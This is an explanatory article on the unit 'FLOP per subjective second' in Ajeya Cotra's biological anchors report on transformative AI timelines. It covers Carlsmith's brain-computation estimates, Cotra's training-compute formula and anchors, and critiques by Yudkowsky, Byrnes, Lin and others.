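# FLOP per subjective second in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

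## What the unit measures

FLOP per subjective second measures how much computation an AI model uses while it runs, with the model's speed divided out. Ajeya Cotra uses it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (July 2020), a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) that she wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. The draft opens with a notice that it is a work in progress and does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Cotra wanted to know when an AI project could first afford enough computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that, once many copies of it were at work, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), she defined this change more exactly as the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead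 of every 25. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Cotra reasons that a machine that can do a person's work may need about as much computation as a human brain performs, after adjusting for how good the engineering is. Four of her six estimates of training computation use a figure of this kind, which she puts at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second for a transformative model. She uses subjective seconds because software, unlike a brain, can run at different speeds depending on the hardware its owners pay for, so a comparison per second of clock time would depend on the hardware as much as on the model.

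### From operations to subjective seconds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second of clock time. FLOP/s describes the speed of hardware, or of a brain if one treats the brain as a computer. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, according to Joe Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy study of the brain's computation.

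A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually make one forward pass per token. Training adjusts the parameters on data until the model performs well. Cotra's unit concerns inference, which means running the finished model.

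Cotra notes that a simple feedforward network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. The ratio differs in other designs, and she puts the typical range at 1 to 100. Some models, such as the mixture-of-experts model GShard, use only a small fraction of their parameters in any one pass. Partly because of this variation, she starts with computation and derives the number of parameters later. Computation is easier to compare across designs, including conventional programs that have hardly any learned parameters.

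A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. The word "subjective" implies nothing about experience. Cotra's illustration, from Part 1 of the draft, is reading, and Anson Ho reproduces it in a footnote to his 2022 summary for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. People read about 3 to 4 words of non-technical text per second, so one subjective second for a language model is however long the model needs for 3 to 4 words. Now take a model that runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the human brain and also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words per second. It gets through 1,000 subjective seconds in each second of clock time, and in each of them it performs about as many FLOP as a person does. As a formula, with F for FLOP per subjective second:

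F = (FLOP/s) ÷ (subjective seconds per second of clock time)

For a person the divisor is 1 by definition, which is why an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s can enter the comparison without conversion. An equivalent form is more convenient for neural networks:

F = (FLOP per forward pass) × (forward passes per subjective second)

The first factor is a property of the network. The second depends on how much material a human processes in a second and how finely the network divides it.

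### GPT-3 at human speed

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, processing one token takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Cotra counts the 300 billion tokens of its training text as about 100 billion subjective seconds of human reading, or 3 tokens per subjective second. F is therefore about 10^12, a thousandth of her central estimate for the brain. This figure is rough. A token is on average a little shorter than a word, so reading 3 to 4 words per second means reading 4 or 5 tokens, which would put F between 1.4 and 1.8 × 10^12. Comparing the model's writing with human typing, which Cotra's figures put at slightly more than one word per second, gives about 5 × 10^11. These differences matter little in a forecast whose main inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

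F depends on the FLOP a model needs to process a whole sentence, whatever the size of its tokens. FLOP per token is a simpler measure, but it is an adequate substitute only when comparing models that divide text in the same way. If a network of GPT-3's size processed text one letter at a time, it would still use 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, but it would need about four times as many forward passes to get through the same sentence, so F would be about four times higher.

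F also doesn't measure how fast a model thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that speed for a language model running on an Nvidia A100 chip. An efficient matrix multiplication takes around 100 microseconds, and a model with 100 layers has to do about 200 of them one after another, so each token takes about 20 milliseconds. Since each token depends on the ones before it, the model can produce about 50 in sequence per second. For GPT-3, that would be 17 subjective seconds per second of real time. Some people have concluded that AI thinks millions of times faster than humans because the chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while a synapse fires 1 to 100 times per second. A faster chip would increase the model's speed without changing F. Removing layers would also increase it, but the result would be a smaller model with a lower F, and probably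 a worse one.

Running many copies doesn't change the FLOP per subjective second either. Suppose some hardware delivers 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the figure the post gives for both the human brain and Nvidia's H100 chip, and all of it runs GPT-3 with no practical losses. The hardware then processes about 2,900 tokens per second, enough for 57 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. Together, the 57 copies go through about 950 subjective seconds every second. Dividing 10^15 by 950 again gives about 10^12 FLOP per subjective second.

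Cotra needs a unit that doesn't depend on how fast the model runs because she does not expect training to happen at human pace. She imagines a model spending a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, perhaps in a few hours of clock time, a speed-up of nearly nine thousand times. In a footnote, she points out that a researcher can choose how many forward passes to run per second, but the network determines the number of FLOP in each pass. Her estimate accounts for tasks that take subjective years through the effective horizon length, which is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model helped.

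### What counts as the same data

The definition requires a human and a model to process the same amount of data, which is easy to arrange for prose, since both can read the same text, and nearly as easy for games. Cotra credits AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, with 400,000 subjective years of play during training, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota, with 7,000. One second of play at human speed counts as one subjective second, however quickly the training computers ran it. F is then the FLOP in a forward pass times the number of passes in a second of play, which would be 4 to 10 if the program had to match human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds. This matches the human and the program on playing time but not on the information they receive. OpenAI Five received the state of the game from the software as a list of numbers, while its human opponents watched a screen.

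"As much data" is hard to take literally as a quantity of information, because estimates of how much information passes through a person differ widely depending on what is measured. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) collects several of these estimates in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The retina sends about 10^7 bits per second to the brain. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister put the input of all the senses together near 10^9, and the output of human behaviour near 10. An older table gives conscious processing a ceiling of about 40. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the figure for behaviour is low because it measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, while variations that leave the text unchanged add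 nothing.

Zheng and Meister studied the brain, and applying their figures to Cotra's unit requires a small inference beyond their work. Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a four-letter token carries about 4 bits. The table shows how the figure for GPT-3 changes with the point in the nervous system used as the human standard.

| Human rate used as the standard | Bits per second | Tokens per subjective second | F for GPT-3 |
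|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in behaviour | 10 | 2.5 | 9 × 10^11 |
| Conscious processing | 40 | 10 | 3.5 × 10^12 |
| Output of the retina | 10^7 | 2.5 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^17 |
| All sensory input | 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^19 |

F varies by a factor of a hundred million across the rows, although the network and its arithmetic stay the same. In the last row, GPT-3 performs about 90,000 times as many FLOP per subjective second as Cotra's central estimate for the brain, which nobody would accept as a description of GPT-3. Her reading example avoids this result by counting words. Three tokens carry about 12 bits, close to the rate for behaviour, while a reader's eyes send the brain about a million times as much information in the same time.

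Pictures count against using the low rate for everything. A common input for image-recognition networks is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 1.2 million bits before compression. At the retina's rate, a person takes this in within an eighth of a second, which is about right for a glance. At 10 bits per second, it would take 33 hours. Text therefore seems to call for the behavioural rate and pictures for the sensory one, so no single number of bits per second fits both. In practice, the subjective second has to mean the time a person would spend on the same material for the same purpose. This definition works where people have a settled pace, as they do in reading, but it works less well for a medical scan, which a passer-by takes in at a glance and a radiologist may study for minutes.

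*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit of 10 bits per second applies only to deliberate thought. They argue that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and handles most of the information passing through a person. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s includes the brain's share of that activity, while GPT-3's F covers only the processing of words. If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, much of the thousandfold gap between GPT-3 and the brain reflects work that GPT-3 doesn't do, and the gap for reading alone would be smaller.

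The last hard case is a language model that writes thousands of tokens of working, which the user may never see, before it answers. Many models now do this, but hardly any did in 2020. Suppose a model of GPT-3's size writes 6,000 such tokens and then an answer of 300. If every token counts as data, the run lasts 2,100 subjective seconds, or 35 minutes, and F is still 10^12. If only the answer counts, the same computation takes 100 subjective seconds and F rises to about 2 × 10^13. Cotra suggested a similar approach, in which researchers might train models on short steps of verbal reasoning and chain many together to reach a complex decision, but she presented this as a way to shorten the effective horizon and did not connect it with the unit.

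Counting every token fits the rest of Cotra's scheme better. A person who stops to think still uses the brain's full FLOP/s while taking in little new information, and the scheme counts that time in full. Counting every token also keeps F a property of the model, whereas the other method would make F depend on how long a user lets the model work. However, the rate of 3 tokens per subjective second comes from people reading finished prose, so we can't infer from it how many tokens of a model's reasoning correspond to a second of human thought.

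## From the brain's computation to a figure for a model

Cotra reached 10^16 FLOP per subjective second by starting from a central estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match a human brain. She multiplied this by ten because she expected the machine learning of 2020 to use computation less efficiently than the brain does. The brain estimate comes from a long study by a colleague, and the factor of ten is mostly her own judgement.

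### How much computation would match the brain

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. This differs from asking for the minimum, or for the number of FLOP/s the brain "really" performs. His shorter summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, explains the difference with a bridge. Someone who wants to build in brick, and has only a steel bridge to study, can work out how many bricks would replace the steel. That number would be enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer.

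Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce their contribution to a task. A cell contributes through the signals it sends to other cells, so the model can leave out anything inside the cell that doesn't affect those signals. Neurons signal mainly with electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons at junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a spike arrives at each one 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron costs about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated:

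(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Cotra gives the firing rate as 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and the upper figure only doubles the top of the range. Some earlier authors assumed much higher rates. Nick Bostrom used 100 spikes per second in 1998, which would raise the top of the range a hundredfold.

Neurons also need computation to determine when they fire. There are about 10^11 of them, and at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, they also come to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In her interview with Filan, Cotra said she doesn't expect neurons to dominate the total because synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one. For neurons to dominate, the processes inside each one would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as those at a synapse. Her central estimate is roughly one FLOP per synapse per second,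 or 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith used three other methods as checks. The functional method takes the FLOP/s a computer needs to approximate the work of one part of the brain and scales that up to the whole brain. The limit method works out how many FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts, using Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move signals.

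| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Hans Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | An image classifier set against the visual cortex (high-end case) | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | Ceiling of 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
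| Communication | Signal traffic in brains and supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The visual cortex row shows how loose these calculations are. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching that rate would take 10^10 FLOP/s. In the high-end case, Carlsmith supposes that fully human performance would take 1,000 times as much, or 10^13 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies between 0.003 and 0.03 percent of the brain. Dividing 10^13 by those shares gives the figures in the table. He calls his estimates of both the multiplier and the brain share "very made-up". He didn't check the communication estimates, and he doesn't treat the limit method as conclusive, because the brain need not work by anything like standard FLOP.

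Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. A very detailed neural network model of a single neuron could support that higher figure. He finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing. Neurons are noisy and redundant, and the mechanistic method of counting would overstate a computer chip's capacity if someone applied it to one.

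He also warns that he is a philosopher by training, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. His estimate assumes ample memory and bandwidth, which real projects often lack. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths it needed, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

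### The factor of ten

The brain estimate could not be used directly as F for a model, because the F a model needs for a given job should fall as algorithms improve, while the brain's computation stays the same. Rohin Shah (2020), in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, explains that a forecaster in 1980 who used the brain's figure would have got the same 10^15, as if the next 40 years of work on algorithms had made no difference. Cotra therefore wanted a conversion specific to the algorithms of 2020.

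For part of her estimate, Cotra drew on Paul Christiano's comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, guesses that a kidney uses half a watt, while a dialysis machine draws about 170 watts averaged over the week. Solar cells convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves, but he estimates that they take about 4,000 days to produce as much energy as was used to make them, while the fastest-growing water plants take about half a day. He puts cameras about three orders of magnitude behind the eye. He found that human artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four orders of magnitude.

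Cotra cited two factors that offset part of this gap. Engineers can copy nature's solutions, which partly makes up for evolution's much longer search. A transformative model also has less to do than a brain, because it doesn't need the skills that helped people survive in their ancestral environment. She guessed that this reduces the computation needed by one order of magnitude, and she told Filan that she subtracted it after adding a couple for inferior engineering.

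She also compared existing models with animals. The StarCraft program AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call them about equally sophisticated. GPT-3 uses somewhat more, and she thought it more sophisticated than a bee. If these judgements are right, the algorithms of 2020 were roughly as efficient as nature's and needed no penalty. But the judgements are hard to assess. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), asked what AlphaStar and a bee were supposed to be equally impressive at, since they do such different things.

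Christiano's comparison has a different weakness. It mostly measures energy and manufacturing cost, while Cotra's factor is a ratio between two amounts of computation. For computers, he compares Nvidia's V100 chip, which performs about 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts, with a brain performing 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, which makes the brain about 300 times as efficient. But 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 10^15, is the estimate that Cotra wanted to convert. Because the comparison assumes the brain's FLOP/s and measures the power needed to perform them, it doesn't show how many FLOP a trained network needs to do the same work.

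Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reported a similar objection from David Schneider-Joseph in 2026. He argued that the comparisons involving kidneys, leaves and chips had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This isn't quite right for chips, because Christiano thinks computers became about three orders of magnitude more energy-efficient after 2000. However, Cotra's forecast accounts for cheaper hardware separately, in the price of computation, so better hardware should not change F as well. Schneider-Joseph's objection therefore succeeds against most of the evidence for the factor of ten. The exception is the comparison with animals, which did concern the algorithms of the time but depends on an impression of how intelligent a bee is.

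According to Shah, Cotra allowed for a large error in moving from the brain to the model by adding two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation. If those two orders were the whole standard deviation and the logarithm of F followed a normal distribution, about a third of the probability would lie outside the range from 10^14 to 10^18. The uncertainty about the brain widens the distribution further, so dropping the factor of ten would move the median by at most half a standard deviation.

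### Whether brain-like computation is enough

The figure is useful only if a model with a brain's F, after the adjustment, could do a brain's work. That takes software as well as hardware. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could already have run ten or more models at 10^16 FLOP/s, and Alexander jokes that we should therefore have had ten AIs, but the software was missing. Cotra told Filan that forecasts from the 1990s, which expected general AI once brain-sized hardware became cheap, had underestimated how much it would take to find that software. She assumes that training can find it in a network of about that size.

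Her own figures allow a rough test of the premise. She puts a mouse's brain at about 10^12 FLOP/s, because it has about 10^12 synapses, and GPT-3's F is also about 10^12. Equal F evidently doesn't bring equal abilities, since only GPT-3 can write a passable essay and only the mouse can find food and run along a wall. F might still indicate how much a system can learn in total, with training determining what it learns, but testing that would require a way to compare abilities as different as essay writing and foraging. The premise is easier to apply to the model Cotra has in mind, which has roughly a human's profile of abilities. As Shah notes, an unbalanced model, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, would probably be cheaper to build and could still be transformative.

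Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the inference from brains to machines altogether. In a 2021 essay, he called forecasting from biology a trick that never works, because different designs consume resources differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, and he sees no reason why a count of operations should be more informative. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and infers that a spaceship must be as big as the moon.

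The comparison with the moon is unfair in one respect, because the people who developed neural networks took ideas from the brain, whereas nobody designed rockets by studying the moon. That gives some reason to expect brains and neural networks to need similar amounts of computation, but it can't show that the amounts are within a factor of ten, or even a thousand, of each other. Carlsmith's bridge analogy has the same limitation, since a builder could know how many bricks would replace one steel bridge without knowing how many the best brick bridge needs.

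Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI might work like a brain, gives a more specific reason to doubt Cotra's number. In his own estimate of the hardware needed for general AI, he compares how much useful thinking the brain and GPT-3 get out of each FLOP. He doesn't believe the brain gets dramatically more, and he suspects it gets less. If so, a well-designed program could match the brain with less computation than a model of its neurons and synapses would use, and Cotra should have divided by something instead of multiplying by ten. Byrnes anticipates the reply that GPT-3 is much smaller than a brain, and that human intelligence may depend on that difference in size. In that case, GPT-3's efficiency at the tasks it can do would be weak evidence of how much computation the abilities it lacks would take.

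Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defends the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing that it has most of the specific weaknesses he has heard people point out. He also answered Yudkowsky directly, saying that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions about how transformative AI will come about that Cotra explicitly doesn't make. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, as Epoch AI points out in its summary, so the date when someone can afford it is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. If researchers find a cheaper design, as Yudkowsky expects, transformative AI comes sooner and the bound still holds.

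This answers Yudkowsky and Byrnes well, but it changes what the figure means. As a bound, 10^16 is an amount of computation that would probably be enough, and the true requirement could be far lower. But according to Alexander, Cotra saw reasons to treat the single-model scenario as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, and settled on using it as a central estimate. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that use.

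An upper bound also depends on Cotra's brute-force assumption that the architectures of 2020 would become transformative if made large enough and trained for long enough. Jennifer Lin questioned this assumption in an external review of the draft, arguing that an architecture might have limits that no amount of computation can overcome. In that case, no value of F would be high enough.

Lin did not accept the universal approximation theorem as evidence that neural networks will scale, though some people find it reassuring. The theorem states that a sufficiently large feedforward network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but training might never find them. Lin thought a better way to settle such questions was the approach of Roberts and colleagues, who derived a theory of how simple feedforward networks behave as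 they grow. If such a network becomes infinitely wide at a fixed depth, it stops learning new internal features, so extra size doesn't always bring extra ability. A similar theory for other architectures might reveal their limits in advance. Lin granted that she had no clear argument that more advanced architectures would fail to scale. One reader replied that he could find no mention of the theorem in Cotra's draft.

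Cotra allowed for this kind of failure by assigning a 10 percent probability to all six of her estimates falling well short of the computation required. Lin's review suggests that 10 percent was too low given the evidence at the time. Later evidence has been more favorable to Cotra. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reported in 2026 that models had mostly kept improving with scale as the scaling laws predicted, without a change of paradigm.

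## From a second of inference to the cost of training

Ten to the sixteenth FLOP per subjective second is the cost of running a transformative model for one second at human speed. The cost of training depends also on how many subjective seconds of data the model has to process before it is any good. In Part 3 of her draft, Cotra puts the two together in one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

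F is FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds per sample, where one sample is just enough data to show whether a small change to the model helped. K × P^α is the number of samples, where P is the number of parameters. Multiplying the three gives a result in FLOP, because seconds and samples cancel. In Cotra's worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many samples.

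### Why F counts twice

Cotra derives the parameter count, P, from F. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, so she estimates how many passes per second a transformative model would make at human speed. If parameters resemble synapses, the model would use each one 0.1 to 2 times per second. People speak about 2.5 words per second in conversation, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second. Matching human reaction times would take 4 to 10. She settles on 0.1 to 10 passes per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model with an F of 10^16 would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.

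The middle of that range, counting in powers of ten, is 10^15. Cotra goes somewhat lower because a model with fewer parameters needs less data, which gives researchers a reason to make each parameter do more work. For simplicity she divides F by about 30:

P = 10^16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

This is close to the number of synapses in the brain. GPT-3 uses fewer FLOP per parameter than Cotra assumes, about 6 per subjective second. A transformative model with GPT-3's ratio would have five times as many parameters, and training it would take nearly four times as much compute.

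Because P rises with F, a larger F means that each second of data takes more compute to process and that the model needs more seconds of data. With α at 0.8, training compute grows as F × F^0.8, or F^1.8, so ten times the F means about 63 times the training compute. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude. Her tenfold allowance for the inefficiency of 2020's algorithms multiplies training compute by 63, and Carlsmith's main range for the brain, which spans four orders of magnitude, becomes a range of more than seven orders of magnitude in training compute.

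The effect is stronger if α is higher. In a comment on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a link post by nostalgebraist (2022) about a DeepMind paper, Jacob Hilton took the paper to imply that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. α would then equal 1, and a model with ten times the F would take a hundred times as much computation to train. He calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would need ten times as much computation as Cotra's exponent implies.

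### How much data makes one sample

H is the input Cotra is least certain about. Epoch AI suggests that for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the length of the sentence might be enough to judge a small change to the model. For a model that runs a company, judging such a change could take years.

The length of a task is only a loose guide to H. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra expects the horizon for a model that handles such calls to be much shorter, because much of the training goes into producing sensible English, which may be possible to judge from a single token. She puts a Dota game at about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five learned to play strongly with a horizon of about 2 minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy over the whole game didn't matter much.

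Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubts that researchers can write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to produce one, a process known as meta-learning. Evolution produced one by selecting animals over many generations, which lasted months or years on average. She takes that generation length as a naive default for H.

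She also lists ways around it. People can reward a model at once for actions they expect to help later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. A skill that plays out over years may also be simple enough to learn from very few examples, which would keep the average horizon short. In one of her schemes for mixing skills, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next timescale up, and so on to a billion seconds. Nobody knows the value of q. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2, which changes the compute needed for training by a factor of about 150,000.

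An early reader of the draft complained about the units. Cotra first defines the horizon as an amount of data, then gives it in subjective seconds, and then uses it in the formula as subjective seconds per sample. The last two are consistent because a sample is by definition one horizon long, but the reader called the step from data to seconds a leap of faith. That step is harmless for a language model. If a subjective second covers six tokens instead of three, GPT-3's F doubles, but its training text lasts half as many subjective seconds, so the total stays the same.

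The objection is stronger when H comes from biology. A one-year horizon taken from the lives of animals is a year of whatever an animal sees and does. Multiplying it by F assumes that a year of a model's data is about as useful, and the formula can't be used to test that assumption.

Another reader asked why doubling the horizon should exactly double the data. Cotra replied that it would in clean artificial cases. For example, if someone inserted a blank screen after every frame of an Atari game, she would expect training to need twice the computation. She agreed that real problems might follow some other rule, and said this doubt made her put more weight both on short horizons and on the possibility that all her estimates were too low.

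### Three horizons and their medians

Cotra splits the possible values of H into three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude, and treats each range as a separate hypothesis. Within each range, she considers every order of magnitude equally likely. The last column of the table is the product of her median values of F, H and P^α and a K of 1,700.

| Horizon | H in subjective seconds | Median H | Weight | Cotra's median, FLOP | Epoch AI's median, FLOP | Product of the medians, FLOP |
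|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10^3 | 32 seconds | 20% | 10^31 | 10^32 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 8.8 hours | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^35 |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 1 year | 15% | 10^38 | 10^37 | 2 × 10^38 |

Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long-horizon range. This must be a mistake, because a median of one year requires a lower end of 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Epoch AI's summary swaps two of the weights, putting 15 percent on short horizons and 20 percent on long ones.

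Median training compute should rise a thousandfold from each row to the next, because only H differs between the rows and its median rises by that factor. Instead, Cotra's figures rise by a factor of about 3,000 and Epoch AI's by about 300. Rounding could account for both. If the true medians were 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37, the first and last would lie halfway between two powers of ten. Cotra and Epoch AI may have rounded them in opposite directions. The summary in Astral Codex Ten supports this guess, since it puts the training compute for a model with 10^15 parameters at H × 10^30 FLOP, which gives exactly those three figures.

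Even then, the formula's results are about seven times too high in every row. For the genome anchor, which uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, the result is about twelve times too high. A K of 170 would bring all four results within a factor of two of the medians. So would an F of 10^15, the figure for the brain itself, if P stayed at 3 × 10^14. Part 3 does not explain the difference. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the work, that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that there might well be errors. An error of a factor of ten matters less here than in most forecasts, since neighbouring rows of the table differ by a factor of a thousand.

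### Trying the formula on smaller models

Cotra applies the formula to a smaller problem, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, and she assumes a horizon of one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with an F of 10^11 and 3 × 10^9 parameters:

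3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra calls optimistic for 2020, training would cost about $200 million. The formula in the draft has 10^11 in place of 3 × 10^9, which would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or $4 billion. Evidently she typed F instead of P, since her stated result is correct for P.

The example is meant to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. If teaching a model to learn video games cost $200 million, it is no surprise that nobody had paid for it. The framework is therefore consistent with the failures of the time, but this is a weak test of it, because a real limit of the architectures would have produced the same failures.

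GPT-3 allows a better check because the amount of computation used to train it is known. Multiplying its F of about 10^12 by the 10^11 subjective seconds of text it was trained on gives 10^23 FLOP, while the actual total was about 3 × 10^23. The totals differ by a factor of three because F covers only the forward pass. Training also includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

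If K only counts samples, the formula leaves out the backward pass, which is two thirds of training compute. But K may be large enough to make up for this, whether or not Cotra meant it to. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, K × P^α comes to about 1.7 × 10^12 samples. If each sample is one token, that is nearly six times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, and the formula gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the compute actually used.

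### Anchors that replace part of the formula

The genome anchor keeps F at 10^16 and changes P. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and Cotra uses this as the parameter count, 7.5 × 10^8. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Since evolution selected genomes over whole lives, she uses only long horizons, from 1 to 32 subjective years. Her median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, and she gives the anchor a weight of 10 percent. F enters the calculation only once, because a larger F no longer increases the number of parameters.

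Such a model would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, where ordinary networks perform 1 to 100. Cotra doubts that researchers could design one soon, because they would need to know much more about how genes build a brain. She finds it more plausible that the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons. She uses the video game example again to argue against both readings. Mice have about as much genetic information as people, so if the genome set the amount of data, a model that learned games like a person should have cost less than $3 million to train. Several groups had tried to get models to learn complex skills this quickly, and none had succeeded.

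Two other anchors do not use the formula. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by the 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, that a person takes to reach full productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra moves the median up by three orders of magnitude, mainly because models need much more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She then moves the median up again, to 10^28, because companies could already afford the lower amounts of computation and had not produced a transformative model with them. She gives this anchor a weight of 5 percent.

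Steven Byrnes defended the lifetime anchor in a 2021 essay on brain-inspired AI. He thinks researchers may work out the brain's learning algorithms and write them as code, and that the resulting program should learn from experience about as efficiently as a person does. The amount of text GPT-3 needed would then be a poor guide to how much data the new program would need. This is a good reply to the argument from data, but it doesn't show that Cotra's 5 percent was too low for the question she asked. Her estimates concern the algorithms of 2020 and whatever researchers could add in two to five years, while Byrnes's program needs a discovery that nobody had made. His argument bears more on her forecast of later progress, where one such discovery could reduce the compute needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

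The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Cotra supposes the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, which performs roughly 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. The human brain hardly affects the figure. Cotra gives this anchor a weight of 10 percent and thinks training would probably succeed with less computation, since evolution involved far larger populations than necessary and selected on very noisy signals.

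### The cost of a world to learn in

All of these estimates count computation inside the model or the brain but not in the environment around it. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that neurons only do something useful in response to a world, so rerunning evolution would require simulating the world too. He thinks this could add many orders of magnitude to the computation required, although he can't say how many.

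Cotra had discussed the problem in Part 4 of the draft. A model that learns from text, code or video needs almost no computation for its environment, and she thought such data would probably be enough. If a model had to learn in a simulated world, she still expected the model to use most of the computation. Programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves, and she saw no reason for the computation needed to simulate worlds to grow faster than that needed to run the models trained in them. She wasn't confident of either point.

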